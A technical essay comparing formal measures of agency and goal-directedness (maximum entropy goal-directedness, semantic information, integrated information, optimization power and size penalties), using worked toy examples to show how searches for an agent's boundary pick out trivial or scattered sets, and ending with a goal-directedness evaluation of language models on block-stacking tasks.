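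MEG(**D**; **T**) ≤ MEG(**D**; **M**)

The proof translates each goal about **T** into a goal about **M**. Given a utility function U_T, we assign to each intermediate outcome m the average utility of what follows from it:

U_M(m) = Σ P(**T** = t | **M** = m) × U_T(t)

The sum is over the outcomes t. Since **M** screens off **D**, the probabilities in this formula don't depend on the policy. Every policy therefore has the same expected utility under U_M as under U_T, and the entropy step keeps the same policies. So for every goal about **T**, there is a goal about **M** that predicts equally well. Some goals about **M** may not correspond to any goal about **T**, so the score for **M** can be higher.

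For example, suppose a baby sleeps through the night with probability 0.9 if the room is at 20 degrees and 0.5 otherwise, and that nothing else connects the thermostat to the baby. The working thermostat scores 0.69 towards the baby's sleep. We can turn this into a goal about temperature by assigning 0.9 to 20 degrees and 0.5 to both 18 and 22. The thermostat also scores 0.69 towards the temperature, so the two targets tie.

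Suppose the thermostat is stuck and the heater is always on, so the room ends at 20 or 22 with equal probability. This thermostat scores zero towards the baby's sleep, for the same reason that the mouse that always goes left scores zero towards the cheese. It scores 0.69 towards the temperature, because always heating is the unique best policy for making the room as warm as possible. That goal can be expressed in terms of the temperature, but not in terms of the baby's sleep, which comes later.

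The gap can also be smaller. The mouse and the always-open door scored 0.736 towards the cheese. If the target instead records separately whether the mouse went the right way and whether the door was open, their score can get arbitrarily close to 0.886. The utility function can then give the door much more weight than the mouse, so one level of competence no longer has to describe both.

The theorem doesn't apply to every variable that comes between a decision and its result. The heater's warmth comes between the switch and the final temperature, but it doesn't screen off the switch, because the starting temperature affects both the switch and the result. The working thermostat heats the room half the time, so it scores zero when warmth alone is the target. MacDermott and colleagues explain that an agent may want an intermediate variable to take different values in different circumstances,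 so it needn't appear to have a goal about that variable. If the target includes both the warmth and the starting temperature, the score returns to 0.69.

So in a joint search, no later target can score higher than a nearer one that screens it off. A more detailed target never lowers the score, so if **D** and **T** can't overlap, the best target for any candidate is everything outside it. By the theorem, the candidate's Markov blanket scores equally well, because it screens the candidate off from everything else. The blanket consists of the candidate's direct causes, its direct effects, and the other direct causes of those effects. We therefore need to check only one target per candidate. With twenty variables, that means about a million pairs instead of 3.5 billion.

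But the search then tells us little about what an agent is ultimately trying to do. A thermostat installed for a baby's sake and one installed to protect a piano would both count as pursuing a temperature. We could break ties in favour of the latest target in the causal chain, but if sleep makes the baby cheerful in the morning, we would then have to choose cheerfulness over sleep, and so on.

The choice of target can reverse the roles of the thermostat and the room. Suppose a thermometer records whether the room ended at 20 degrees. We can treat the final temperature as the candidate agent and the thermometer's reading as its target. The temperature has three possible values (18, 20 and 22), and it always takes the only one that produces the reading "20". Its score is ln 3 = 1.10, higher than the thermostat's 0.69, so the measure rates the room's temperature as more goal-directed than the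 thermostat.

### Eight variables in a row

If **D** and **T** can't overlap, the whole world can't get the best score, because nothing remains for its goal to be about. But the search might still not settle on a compact agent with an environment around it. A row of eight two-valued variables, X₁ to X₈, shows why.

X₁ is always 0, and each of the others copies the one before it, so the whole row is always 0. The target is everything outside the candidate.

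The block X₁ to X₄ affects the rest of the row only through X₄, which X₅ copies. A goal of keeping the later variables at 0 therefore predicts that X₄ will be 0, but predicts nothing about X₁, X₂ or X₃. The most random policy sets those three at random and makes X₄ independent of them, so they add nothing to the block's score of ln 2 = 0.69. All 28 unbroken blocks that stop before X₈ have this same score, whether they contain one variable or seven. A block that includes X₈ scores zero because it has no effect on anything outside it.

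Another candidate consists of every second variable, namely X₁, X₃, X₅ and X₇. Each has a successor outside the candidate, so a goal of keeping all four successors at 0 predicts all four choices. The score is 4 × ln 2 = 2.77, the highest possible for four two-valued variables. If the utility function adds up separate values for the outside variables, any candidate in this row scores ln 2 for each member whose successor is outside it. Only this set has four such members, so it alone has the highest score.

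A compact agent has most of its causal connections inside its boundary and acts on the world through a few outputs, but in this row the score counts the connections that lead out. Because overlap is banned, a variable can score only if its effects show up outside the boundary, so the search leaves half of the variables outside as evidence of the other half's effects. With overlap allowed, the whole row would score 8 × ln 2 = 5.55, and the scattered set scores exactly half of that. In a row of a hundred variables, the scattered set would score 34.7, while an unbroken block would still score at most 0.69.

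We could require an unbroken block of variables, but then all 28 such blocks would have the same score.

The result depends on the row carrying no information. Suppose X₁ is instead 0 or 1 with equal probability, and the other variables still copy. The block from X₂ to X₇ can then have the goal of making X₈ match X₁. This requires all six variables to pass the signal on reliably, as in the three-part thermostat, so the block scores 6 × ln 2 = 4.16.

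| Candidate | X₁ always 0 | X₁ random |
|---|---|---|
| X₁ to X₄ | 0.69 | 0 |
| X₂ to X₇ | 0.69 | 4.16 |
| X₅ to X₈ | 0 | 0 |
| X₁, X₃, X₅, X₇ | 2.77 | 2.08 |
| The whole row | 0 | 0 |

With a random start, the compact block scores highest, and it excludes both the source of the signal and its destination. This is the best result for the search so far, though it depends on the rule about ties. The six variables would do equally well if any even number of them reversed the signal, so 32 policies are tied. MEG uses the one that matches the actual behaviour. If it instead spread its prediction evenly over all 32, the block's score would fall back to 0.69.

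Real environments contain both kinds of row. Some parts carry signals that something else uses, and many others stay the same. If we put the two rows side by side, a joint search can add their goals together, as it did with the ten mice. The block from the random row and every second variable from the constant row then score 4.16 + 2.77 = 6.93 as one candidate. This candidate combines something like a compact agent with four unrelated variables.

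## Do other measures of agency have the same trivial maxima?

Other measures avoid some of MEG's trivial maxima but have others. Semantic information is zero for the whole world but can be highest for a scattered set. Integrated information can be highest for the whole world, though it is zero for a set of unconnected parts. A physical measure from 2026 seems to give higher scores to tiny triggers. Optimization power usually rises as the candidate expands to include helpful surroundings. Results below without a named source are calculated from the definitions.

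### Information that a system needs to survive

Kolchinsky and Wolpert start from survival instead of goals. Consider a bird that hides food in a forest and remembers where. Its brain and the forest share *mutual information*, the number of bits by which knowing the state of one reduces our uncertainty about the other. (One bit is ln 2, or about 0.69, nats.) If we moved the bird to a random forest, its memories would be useless and it would be more likely to starve. Semantic information is the part of the mutual information that a system needs to survive.

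To measure survival exactly, we divide the world into a system and an environment, and choose a starting distribution and a later time. The lower the entropy of the system's state at that later time, the better it has survived. Only a tiny fraction of the possible arrangements of a body's atoms make a living body, so a system with high entropy is unlikely to be alive. But low entropy doesn't guarantee that the system has remained the same thing, since a human that turned into a rhinoceros could still have low entropy.

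Kolchinsky and Wolpert define three quantities that matter here:

- *Value of information* is how much the system's final entropy rises if we scramble all the mutual information it starts with.
- *Amount of semantic information* is the least mutual information we can leave in place without changing the final entropy. We scramble only part of the information, by making the system unable to tell certain states of the environment apart.
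- *Thermodynamic multiplier* is the value divided by the mutual information. It compares the benefit of the information with the minimum physical cost of acquiring it.

They illustrate these with a simple model. An agent starts in the middle of five locations in a row and knows which one contains food. It walks towards the food and eats once it is at most one location away. If it goes too long without eating, it enters a high-entropy "death" state that it has almost no chance of leaving.

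The agent starts with log₂ 5 = 2.32 bits of mutual information. But it can eat without moving if the food is in any of the middle three locations, so it only needs to know whether the food is far left, nearby or far right. These have probabilities of 1/5, 3/5 and 1/5. The entropy of this distribution is 1.37 bits, which is the amount of semantic information. Scrambling everything the agent knows raises its entropy after five steps by 22.1 bits, so the multiplier is 22.1 / 2.32 = 9.5.

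A rock, by contrast, depends very little on information about its surroundings to persist. If we swapped rocks between fields, they would not crumble any sooner, and a hurricane would last about as long over a different stretch of warm ocean. This is an improvement on MEG, which gave high scores to the rock in the pipe and the door that had rusted open, though neither needs such information to stay intact.

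Kolchinsky and Wolpert suggest that a physical system is an autonomous agent to the extent that it has a lot of semantic information. We could then find agents by searching for the divisions of the world and the timescales that maximize it. They leave open whether the search should maximize the value, the amount, the multiplier or something else, and the choice matters a great deal.

### The whole world scores zero, but a scattered half can win

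If the system is the whole world, there is no environment for it to have information about, so the mutual information is zero. The amount of semantic information can't exceed the mutual information, so it is also zero. The value is zero as well because there is nothing to scramble, and the multiplier is undefined because it is zero divided by zero.

However, mutual information can be highest for an arbitrary set. Suppose there are *n* pairs of coins. The coins in each pair always match, both heads or both tails with equal probability, and different pairs are independent. A pair contributes one bit if the boundary separates its two coins and nothing otherwise. The maximum is therefore *n* bits, reached by taking one coin from every pair. With ten pairs, 1,024 different sets reach this maximum, and the coins within each set are independent of one another.

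These sets can also maximize semantic information. Most correlations don't help anything to survive, but we can easily choose dynamics in which these do. Suppose that a moment later, the left coin of each pair turns to heads if it matches its partner and to tails if it doesn't, while the right coin stays as it is. The left coins then all end up as heads, with zero entropy. If we first scramble the correlations, each left coin ends up as heads or tails at random, and their total entropy is *n* bits. The set of left coins therefore has a value and an amount of *n* bits each, the highest possible, and no other set does as well. The right coins score zero, because their final entropy is the same with or without scrambling.

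This search does break the tie between the 1,024 sets, but it picks ten unconnected coins.

The value of information is also higher when separate agents are grouped together. If ten food-seekers live in ten separate worlds, each with its own food, the value of information for the group is 221 bits. A search that maximizes this value would return the group instead of any one food-seeker, as happened with MEG and the ten mice.

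### Why value per bit favours triggers

Pooling unconnected systems never raises the multiplier above the highest one among them. Ten food-seekers have ten times the value of one but also ten times the mutual information, so their multiplier is still 9.5. If the systems have different multipliers, the pooled multiplier lies between the lowest and the highest.

But the multiplier has a different problem, which one of Kolchinsky and Wolpert's own examples brings out. A hamburger containing a million joules of free energy is in one of two places, and the system only has time to visit one. Knowing the right place takes one bit. Without it, the system goes hungry half the time and loses 500,000 joules on average. At room temperature, the minimum cost of acquiring a bit is about 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules, so the bit is worth roughly 1.7 × 10²⁶ times its cost. (This ignores practical limits on how well the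 system can use the energy.)

The size of this number hardly depends on the system. A hamburger twice as large would double the value of the bit, even if the system that eats it were no cleverer. Information that doesn't affect survival also lowers the multiplier. Kolchinsky and Wolpert describe a system that knows where its food is and also has 1,000 bits of such information, which divide its multiplier by 1,001. A search could undo this by moving the parts that store those bits outside the boundary, as long as this left the value unchanged.

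The ideal system therefore has very little information, but its entropy would rise a great deal if that information were scrambled. Imagine a strongbox that contains a one-bit code and 1,000 switches, all set to 0. If the code matches a certain bit outside the box, the switches stay as they are. If it doesn't match, the box sets each switch at random. The code always matches, so the switches end up with zero entropy. If we scramble the correlation between the two bits, the switches are randomized half the time, and their entropy is about 1,000 / 2 + 1 = 501 bits. The strongbox has a multiplier of 501, more than fifty times that of the food-seeker, and adding more switches would raise it further.

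The code alone can't get the highest score, because the value includes only the system's own entropy. The highest-scoring system combines a tiny trigger with a large store of things the trigger can ruin.

Kolchinsky and Wolpert also suggest choosing the starting distribution by maximization. This would show which information a system could use best. But it seems risky for finding agents, because a strongbox would get credit for a match even if its code had never matched anything.

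### Integrated information and the weakest link

Integrated information theory, best known as a theory of consciousness, also draws boundaries by maximizing a score. The score measures how much a set of parts does as a whole that the parts wouldn't do separately. To calculate this, we cut the set in two, replace the signals that cross the cut with random noise, and measure how much the set's future changes. We try every possible cut and keep the smallest change, written φ. The full theory combines these values into an overall score, Φ, and puts the boundary around the set with the highest Φ.

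This excludes pooled and scattered sets. Cutting between two mice in separate corridors changes nothing, so the pair scores zero. A mouse plus a clock scores zero for the same reason. The scattered set that beat every compact block in the row of eight variables also scores zero, because none of its members directly affects another.

In *Integrated information in the thermodynamic limit*, Aguilera and Di Paolo (2018) tested whether a simplified version of φ could separate an agent from its environment. They used an Ising model with infinitely many units, each of which is either +1 or −1. At every step, each unit tends to take the value that most of the units influencing it had at the previous step.

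The units form two regions of equal size. Units in the agent, A, influence each other and the environment, E. Units in the environment influence only the agent. If m_A and m_E are the average values in the two regions, the next averages are:

m_A′ = tanh(½(J_AA × m_A + J_AE × m_E))

m_E′ = tanh(J_EA × m_A)

J_AA is the strength of the agent's influence on itself, J_AE the strength of the environment's influence on the agent, and J_EA the reverse. When J_AA + J_AE × J_EA is below 2, the averages settle at zero. Above 2, the units start to line up with each other. At this critical point, small changes have very large effects. Just above it, the scores of the agent and of the whole system are approximately:

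φ_A = J_AA × K / √d

φ_AE = J_AE × J_EA × K / √d

Here d is the distance above the critical point, J_AA + J_AE × J_EA − 2, and K is the same in both formulas. Both scores grow without limit as d shrinks, but their ratio stays fixed. The agent has the higher score if it influences itself more strongly directly than through the environment.

Aguilera and Di Paolo set J_AE and J_EA equal and found that the agent scored higher at a coupling of 0.8, while the whole system scored higher at 1.2. The formulas show where the switch happens:

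| Coupling with the environment | Direct influence on itself at the critical point | Influence through the environment | Higher score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 1.36 | 0.64 | Agent, by a factor of 2.1 |
| 1.0 | 1.00 | 1.00 | Tie |
| 1.2 | 0.56 | 1.44 | Whole system, by a factor of 2.6 |

The whole world can still score highest, but only when the agent depends heavily on its environment. That may be reasonable. If someone relies on a notebook for most of their memory, there is a case for drawing the boundary around both the person and the notebook. The environment alone scores zero, because its units don't influence each other.

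In their conference paper *Integrated Information and Autonomy in the Thermodynamic Limit*, Aguilera and Di Paolo (2018) gave the agent separate sensor and motor regions, let the environment influence itself, and found a similar result. At a coupling of 0.8, the agent scored highest. At 1.2, the whole system scored highest near the critical point, although the agent still did when feedback from its motor region to its sensors was strong.

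For a boundary search, the most important detail is that the least damaging cut in these models always isolates a single unit. If 1,000 units all influence each other, isolating one severs its 999 outgoing connections, whereas splitting the units into halves severs 250,000 connections in each direction. So φ measures how much the system would be affected by losing its least important unit, not how much one half depends on the other.

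Losing one unit would normally have very little effect on a very large system. This is why Aguilera and Di Paolo concentrate on critical points, where the loss of one unit can affect all the others. Away from critical points, even an infinite system has a finite φ, and the conference version of their paper notes that the score per unit tends to zero.

Unlike the units within a region of these models, the parts of a real mouse differ from one another. The score of any set can't be higher than the damage done by isolating its least important part, so including a whisker that the mouse hardly uses limits the whole mouse's score to the effect of isolating that whisker. Maximizing the score therefore favors removing minor parts until only a tightly connected core remains, which might be a small piece of the brain.

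Trimming doesn't always raise the score, however. In a version of the model with only one region, the whole system scored higher than any fraction of it. Every unit in that version matters equally, so leaving some out removes connections without removing a weak link.

The answer also depends on how we treat everything outside the candidate. The standard theory replaces it with random noise. Aguilera and Di Paolo found that this moves the critical point, because the replaced units no longer push the remaining ones in any direction. If half the units in the one-region model became noise, the connections would have to be twice as strong to reach the critical point. When they instead froze the outside in its current state, the score of a part fell to zero exactly where it should have been highest. They therefore let the outside run normally. This seems sensible, but it makes the boundary depend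 on a modelling choice as well as on the system.

They also tuned an agent with two regions to keep its integration high in five different environments. The tuning succeeded, and φ kept growing without limit over a wide range of couplings, from about −1.21 to 1.21. But the tuning only required the agent to score higher than either of its regions, not higher than the agent and environment together, so its success doesn't show that a search would have put the boundary around the agent.

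Nothing in these models has a goal, either. A is the "agent" because it influences itself, and a magnet near its critical temperature also influences itself. We can use integrated information to identify which parts belong together, but we would need another measure to determine whether they are pursuing anything.

### A physical theory that defines the agent by maximization

Fagan (2026), in *Toward a Physical Theory of Intelligence*, makes the boundary search part of the definition of an agent. The agent is whatever choice of boundary and internal encoding maximizes two ratios at once:

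χ = W / I_irr

κ = W / I_rev

W is the work the system causes in its environment, compared with what would have happened with a passive boundary. I_irr is the information it processes irreversibly, as when a computer erases a bit, and I_rev is the information it preserves during processing. Fagan calls χ intelligence and κ consciousness, but does not intend κ as a claim about experience.

The definition has several safeguards. The system must be connected, meaning we can't divide it into parts that evolve independently. This excludes the ten mice and the ten coins. The environment may affect the system only through the boundary. The encoding must keep the distinctions the work depends on and drop the ones that don't help. The whole world also scores badly, because it has no environment in which to do work.

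But W does not exclude a trigger. Unlike the value of information, it counts all the effects of the system's action, wherever they happen. Fagan intends this, and gives the example of a single bit flip that sets off a large automated response.

Suppose a switch erases one bit, or 0.69 nats, and releases a million joules from a fuel tank. Its χ is about 1.4 million joules per nat. If we include the operator who decided when to press it, and her brain irreversibly processed a billion nats while she was deciding, the work is still a million joules, so χ falls to 0.001 joules per nat. κ also falls, because she preserves far more information than the switch does, so both ratios are higher for the switch alone, even though the operator made the decision.

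The theory has versions of both ratios that count only work serving the operator's goal, but these still leave her outside the boundary. The switch goes off exactly when she presses it, so it does the same useful work whether or not the boundary includes her. The rule about preserving distinctions doesn't require including her either, because the only distinction the switch needs is between on and off.

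The sections of the paper that define the agent don't prove that a best boundary exists, that the same boundary maximizes both ratios, or that the best boundary is nontrivial. They also contain no worked example comparing boundaries. Fagan later describes endosymbiosis, in which one organism comes to live inside another, as a case where the best boundary changes, but doesn't calculate either ratio before and after. The paper therefore proposes a boundary search but gives little evidence about what the search would find.

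### Optimization power

A simpler measure is how unlikely it would be to get an outcome at least as good as the actual one by chance. In *Measuring Optimization Power* (2008), Eliezer Yudkowsky proposed ranking all possible outcomes by preference, counting those at least as good as the one that happened, and dividing by the total number of outcomes. The negative logarithm of this fraction is the optimization power. A system that achieves the third best of ten outcomes scores −ln(3/10) ≈ 1.20 nats.

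This formula scores an outcome and has no term for an agent, so the boundary has no effect until we specify what would have happened without the candidate. One option is to let the candidate's variables take random values, as MEG's baseline does, and keep everything else the same. We then replace the fraction of outcomes with the probability of doing at least as well in this randomized world, and average the score over the outcomes in the actual world.

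We can try this on the mouse that goes the right way 80% of the time and has to get through one or two doors that are always open. The mouse scores zero when it gets no cheese, because every possible outcome is at least as good as that.

| Candidate | MEG, one door | Optimization power, one door | MEG, two doors | Optimization power, two doors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mouse alone | 0.19 | 0.55 | 0.19 | 0.55 |
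| Doors alone | 0.69 | 0.73 | 1.39 | 1.29 |
| Mouse and doors | 0.74 | 1.11 | 1.35 | 1.66 |

Unlike MEG, optimization power keeps the mouse in the agent when there are two doors. But it also includes the doors, and it would include the floor and the air. In this example, including a variable raises the score whenever that variable lets the mouse reach the cheese more often than a random choice would. If the single door were open only 20% of the time, including it would lower the score from 0.37 to 0.22.

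A candidate can also score above zero by luck. When the doors are always open, a clock on the wall scores 0.18, although it has no effect on the mouse. The mouse gets the cheese 80% of the time regardless, and the formula counts each success as slightly surprising. Subtracting 0.18 from every score wouldn't change which candidate scores highest.

Whether optimization power rewards pooling depends on how we combine preferences. Suppose two unconnected systems each achieve the third best of ten outcomes. If a joint outcome counts as at least as good only when it is at least as good for both systems, the fractions multiply and the scores add up to 2.41. If we instead give the outcomes 1 to 10 points and add the two systems' points together, 15 of the 100 combinations are at least as good, and the score is −ln 0.15 = 1.90. This is still higher than the 1.20 that each system scores alone, so a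 pair can outscore its members even when the measure isn't additive.

Ranking outcomes also ignores how much better one is than another. A measure based on utilities could fix this, but in *Optimisation Measures* (2023), Matt MacDermott and Alexander Gietelink Oldenziel argue that a list of desirable properties for such measures can't all hold together. We can see how this sort of conflict arises from just four requirements, chosen here for simplicity:

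1. Multiplying every utility by the same positive number doesn't change the score.
2. A very small change in the utilities changes the score only slightly.
3. The score is zero if all outcomes have the same utility.
4. The score is positive if the system raises expected utility.

Suppose a system raises expected utility, and we repeatedly halve all the utilities. By the first requirement, its score never changes. But the utilities all approach zero, so by the second and third requirements the score must also approach zero. A constant score can approach zero only if it is zero, which contradicts the fourth requirement.

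Giving up additivity doesn't remove the contradiction, because additivity isn't one of these four requirements and the contradiction arises even with a single system. Despite the contradiction, we can still look for a measure that doesn't reward pooling.

MEG violates the second requirement. It ignores the scale of the utilities, but its score drops to zero when they become exactly equal. In the boundary search, a part can therefore get a high score for something that hardly matters. Suppose a twig on the path could lie in one of two positions, and it always lies in the one that raises the mouse's chance of getting the cheese by a tenth of a percentage point. As a candidate agent, the twig scores 0.69 nats, the same as a mouse that always finds the cheese.

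## Does dividing by size or penalizing size help?

None of these repairs picks out the mouse. Dividing the score by size makes the door alone score highest, instead of the mouse-and-door pair. A fixed penalty per variable selects the pair, the door or nothing, depending on how large the penalty is. Penalizing long descriptions can favour almost the whole world. Penalizing cut connections gets rid of the scattered set in the row of eight variables, but still ranks the door above the mouse. The scores below are calculated from the definitions, except for the published results on language models.

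### Dividing by the highest possible score

Dividing MEG by its upper bound, Σ ln |dom D|, gives every candidate a score between 0 and 1. MacDermott and colleagues don't do this.

For the mouse that goes the right way 80% of the time, this is 0.193 / 0.693 = 0.28. The always-open door gets 0.693 / 0.693 = 1.00, and the pair gets 0.736 / 1.386 = 0.53. The pair had the highest raw score, but the door has the highest score after division.

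The division removes some of the distortions. A thermostat that makes 1,440 correct decisions a day scores 1.00, the same as one that makes a single correct decision, so repetition no longer raises the score. Ten mice in separate corridors score 0.28, the same as one mouse, so pooling them no longer raises the score, but it doesn't lower it either.

Normalizing the score only sometimes corrects for how finely we describe a part. If we list 1,000 positions for the door and only one lets the mouse through, the normalized score stays at 1.00, even though the raw score rises tenfold. But if 500 of the 1,000 positions let the mouse through, the raw score stays at ln 2 while the bound rises to ln 1,000, so the normalized score falls to 0.10. A modeller can therefore lower a candidate's normalized score by recording details that don't matter to the goal.

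### Why the best ratio belongs to a single variable

The door's win is an instance of a general result. Let f(**D**) be the score of a set and s(**D**) its size, where the size of a set is the sum of the sizes of its members. Size could be the number of variables or the upper bound on MEG. Suppose that a set never scores more than its members' separate scores added together:

f(**D**) ≤ Σ f(D)

Let r be the highest ratio of score to size among the members. Then f(D) ≤ r × s(D) for each member, and adding these up gives:

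f(**D**) ≤ Σ f(D) ≤ r × Σ s(D) = r × s(**D**)

Dividing by s(**D**) shows that the set's ratio is at most r, which one of its members achieves alone. Similarly, a team's average can't be higher than its best player's score. So if we divide by size, some single variable always has the highest ratio or ties for it.

The result fails when the members score more together than apart, which can happen when members back each other up. Suppose a burning house has two smoke alarms that both always sound, and the target is whether the family wakes up. Each alarm alone scores zero, because the other would have woken the family anyway.

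The two alarms do affect the outcome as a pair. If the goal hypothesis gives each alarm the same probability r of sounding, the score is 2 ln r + 2 ln 2, which rises with r. But the probabilities stay equal only up to about 0.78. Beyond that, the most random way to reach a given chance of waking the family makes one alarm more reliable than the other, and this predicts two perfect alarms less well. The pair's score therefore peaks at about 0.9 nats, or 0.65 after normalization, compared with zero for either alarm alone.

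This exception matters for real agents because bodies and machines contain many backups, but it doesn't fix the normalized search. No candidate can score above 1.00, and any single variable that always takes the uniquely best option for some goal scores 1.00. If the house also contains an always-open door that some other goal depends on, a joint search selects the door over the two alarms.

A perfectly reliable set can only tie with such a variable. The whole three-part thermostat scores 1.00, and so does its switch. Breaking ties in favour of the larger set would recover the thermostat, but would also group it with every other perfectly reliable part in the world. Favouring the smaller set would select only the switch.

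We could try a gentler correction, dividing by size raised to a power between 0 and 1, such as the square root. For two-valued variables, the pair then scores higher than the door only if the power is below about 0.09. But any power below 1 also favors pooling separate agents. Before dividing, ten identical mice have ten times the score of one, and the divisor grows less than tenfold, so the group still scores higher than a single mouse.

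### A fixed cost per variable

We can subtract a penalty c for each variable in the candidate instead of dividing by its size. If every candidate's score is negative, the search returns nothing, which would at least let us report that a system contains no agent.

| Cost per variable | Mouse | Door | Mouse and door | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 0.17 | 0.67 | 0.70 | Mouse and door |
| 0.10 | 0.09 | 0.59 | 0.54 | Door |
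| 0.50 | −0.31 | 0.19 | −0.26 | Door |
| 0.80 | −0.61 | −0.11 | −0.86 | Nothing |

Adding the mouse to the door raises the raw score by only 0.043, so the pair wins only if the penalty per variable is below that. The door alone wins for penalties between 0.043 and 0.693, and above that nothing does. The mouse alone never wins, and a different formula for the size penalty wouldn't change this. The mouse and the door are both single variables with two options, so any rule based only on score and size ranks the door higher.

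When the score is additive and each variable carries a fixed penalty c, the total is the sum of f(D) − c over the members, so the best set contains every variable whose own score is above c. With ten identical mice, it contains all ten if c is below 0.193 and none if c is above that. It's hard to see why the tenth mouse should belong to the agent whenever the first one does.

The penalty effectively sets a standard of reliability. At 0.1 nats, a two-valued part joins the agent if it does what its goal requires more than about 72% of the time or less than about 28%, since consistent failure also raises MEG. Every part of the world that meets this standard joins the agent, even if it is unrelated to the others.

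A penalty that grows faster than size would discourage large collections. For example, suppose we subtract 0.03 × n² from the score of a set of n variables. Three of the ten mice then score 0.58 − 0.27 = 0.31, slightly more than any other number of mice. But all 120 ways to choose three mice out of ten get this same score.

If we raise the penalty to 0.1 × n², the search returns a single mouse. But suppose there is only one mouse, and it makes ten separate choices, each as accurate as before. The calculation is the same, so the search returns one choice and discards the other nine. To set the penalty correctly, we would need to know in advance how many variables an agent has.

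### Charging for the description

Statisticians often avoid overfitting by penalizing a hypothesis for the length of its description. A boundary is part of our hypothesis about the world, so perhaps we should penalize its description length too. This would give us a principled way to set the size of the penalty, since description length and MEG are both measured in units of information.

Suppose the world has 1,000 variables and we name a boundary by picking it from a list of all the sets of its size. (This ignores the small number of bits needed to state the size.) Naming one variable takes log₂ 1,000, or about 10 bits. There are about 2.6 × 10²³ sets of ten variables, so naming one takes about 78 bits, or 54 nats. A set of 500 takes the most, at about 995 bits. Larger sets take fewer, because we can name the variables we leave out. "All except these ten" takes 78 bits, and "all of them"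 takes almost none.

This penalty is therefore largest for medium-sized sets. If the goal can be about the candidate's own behaviour, the whole world already has the highest score without the penalty, and it also has the shortest description.

Banning overlap between the candidate and the target doesn't help much. Suppose the 1,000 variables are the mouse, the door, the cheese's starting position, whether the mouse gets the cheese, and 996 clocks and lamps that have no effect on the cheese. If the target is whether the mouse gets the cheese, the candidate "everything except the target" scores 0.736, the same as the mouse and door together, because irrelevant additions don't change the score. Describing this candidate takes 10 bits, as many as describing the door, while describing the mouse and door together takes 19. The search therefore ranks a candidate of 999 variables above the door,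 which has a lower score, and above the pair, which has a longer description.

We could use a code in which including a variable always takes many more nats than excluding it. For instance, we might assume beforehand that each variable has a 1% chance of belonging to the agent. Including a variable then takes ln 100 nats and excluding it takes ln (100/99), a difference of ln 99 ≈ 4.6 nats. This code again gives the whole world a large penalty, but the penalty is just a fixed amount per variable, so it has the problems we have already seen.

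We also have to decide how often to apply the penalty. MEG is an average per run of the system, so the total evidence grows with the number of runs, but we only have to describe the boundary once. With a one-time penalty of 4.6 nats per variable, the search returns nothing for the first six runs of the mouse and the door. It returns the door from the seventh run and the pair from the 107th, even though neither the mouse nor the door has changed. With enough data, the penalty becomes negligible and the search again returns the boundary with the highest raw score.

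Description length also depends on the language. A row of 100 variables has 5,050 unbroken blocks, so specifying one takes about 12 bits. The scattered set that scored higher than these blocks has a very short description, "the odd-numbered ones". If we had listed the variables alphabetically instead of by position, the blocks and this set might both need long descriptions. A language that made agents easy to describe would help, but to design it we would already have to know what agents look like.

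### Charging for the connections a boundary cuts

If agents are compact, with most of their connections inside, we could subtract a penalty for each arrow that crosses the boundary. This works well on the row of eight variables in which everything is always 0. The scattered set X₁, X₃, X₅ and X₇ scores 2.77 before the penalty, but all seven arrows cross its boundary, while a block such as X₁ to X₄ scores 0.69 with only one crossing. If the penalty per arrow is more than ½ ln 2 = 0.35 nats, the block scores higher than the scattered set.

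With a random X₁, the block from X₂ to X₇ scores 4.16 and cuts two arrows, so it still ranks first after the penalty. A penalty between 0.35 and 0.69 per cut arrow therefore gives a compact block in both rows, although seven blocks, all starting at X₁, tie in the constant row. This improves on dividing by size or charging a fixed penalty per variable, neither of which would favour a block over a scattered set with the same score and size.

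Penalizing each arrow that a boundary cuts favors the door over the mouse. The door's boundary cuts one arrow. The mouse's cuts two, one coming in from the cheese's position and one going out to the outcome. The mouse's penalty is larger because it responds to the cheese's position, which adds the incoming arrow. The pair's boundary cuts three arrows. The pair scores highest if the penalty is below about 0.02 nats per arrow, and the door scores highest from there up to 0.69 nats.

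Counting arrows penalizes a connection equally whether it carries a lot of information or none, so we might instead penalize the amount of information that crosses the boundary. The mouse does even worse under this penalty. An always-open door never changes, so it transmits no information and its penalty is zero. The mouse takes in 0.193 nats of information about where the cheese is, which equals its score, so subtracting one nat for each nat that comes in reduces its score to zero.

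Penalizing a boundary for the connections it cuts also has trivial solutions. The penalty is lowest when the boundary cuts nothing, either because it surrounds the whole world or because it surrounds something completely disconnected, such as a clock in an empty room. If we forbid these boundaries, the one with the lowest penalty often separates a single loosely attached variable from everything else. Researchers who divide networks into clusters have the same problem, and often divide the size of the cut by the number of connections on each side. This discourages tiny clusters, but it measures how cohesive a part is, not whether it has a goal.

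Penalizing each cut arrow also doesn't stop pooling. The ten mice have no connections with one another, so a single boundary around all of them cuts no more arrows than ten separate boundaries. The search selects all ten mice if the penalty is below 0.096 nats per cut arrow, and none if it is higher.

Fagan combines some of these ideas. Under his rule of minimality, a boundary should leave out variables that require more physical resources without improving prediction or control. His ratio of work to irreversibly processed information has no finite value for a system that processes nothing irreversibly, and he excludes such systems, arguing that they can't have a lasting effect on their environment. But the switch on the fuel tank erases one bit, so it is still allowed.

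### Dividing by what the system is capable of

Suppose the mouse's sense of smell is so poor that it can find the cheese at most 80% of the time. Even if it does as well as its nose allows, its MEG score is 0.19 instead of 0.69, although it may want the cheese as much as a mouse with a perfect nose.

Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, address this by comparing a system with what it could have achieved. Their measure is:

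GD = (actual performance − random performance) / (best performance within its capabilities − random performance)

Each performance is an expected total reward. A system that makes full use of its capabilities scores 1, even if it often fails, and one that does no better than chance scores 0. A negative score means the system does worse than chance, and a score above 1 means someone has underestimated its capabilities.

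The difficulty is finding out what a system is capable of. Everitt and colleagues tested language models on tasks with simulated blocks and on the separate steps of each task. In one task, a model must build the tallest possible tower from two blocks. Each block is between 5 and 10 centimetres tall, and the model can measure it any number of times, with a typical error of 10%. In the matching subtask, the model only has to estimate the height of one block.

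To work out the best performance within a model's capabilities, the researchers added the model's errors from the subtask at random to the true heights of the blocks. They then picked the two blocks that looked tallest and recorded the tower's true height. They repeated this 10,000 times. If the model's actual towers were shorter, it had failed to use an ability it had shown in the subtask.

Another task was to divide the blocks into two towers of nearly equal height. A third was to do this and then build the towers, while the environment replaced 20% of the model's actions with random ones and sometimes inserted irrelevant passages from Wikipedia. A fourth combined measuring, planning and building. The researchers tested eight models from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic in March and April 2025, with three, four and five blocks and 30 random starting points for each task. Newer models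 have since replaced all eight.

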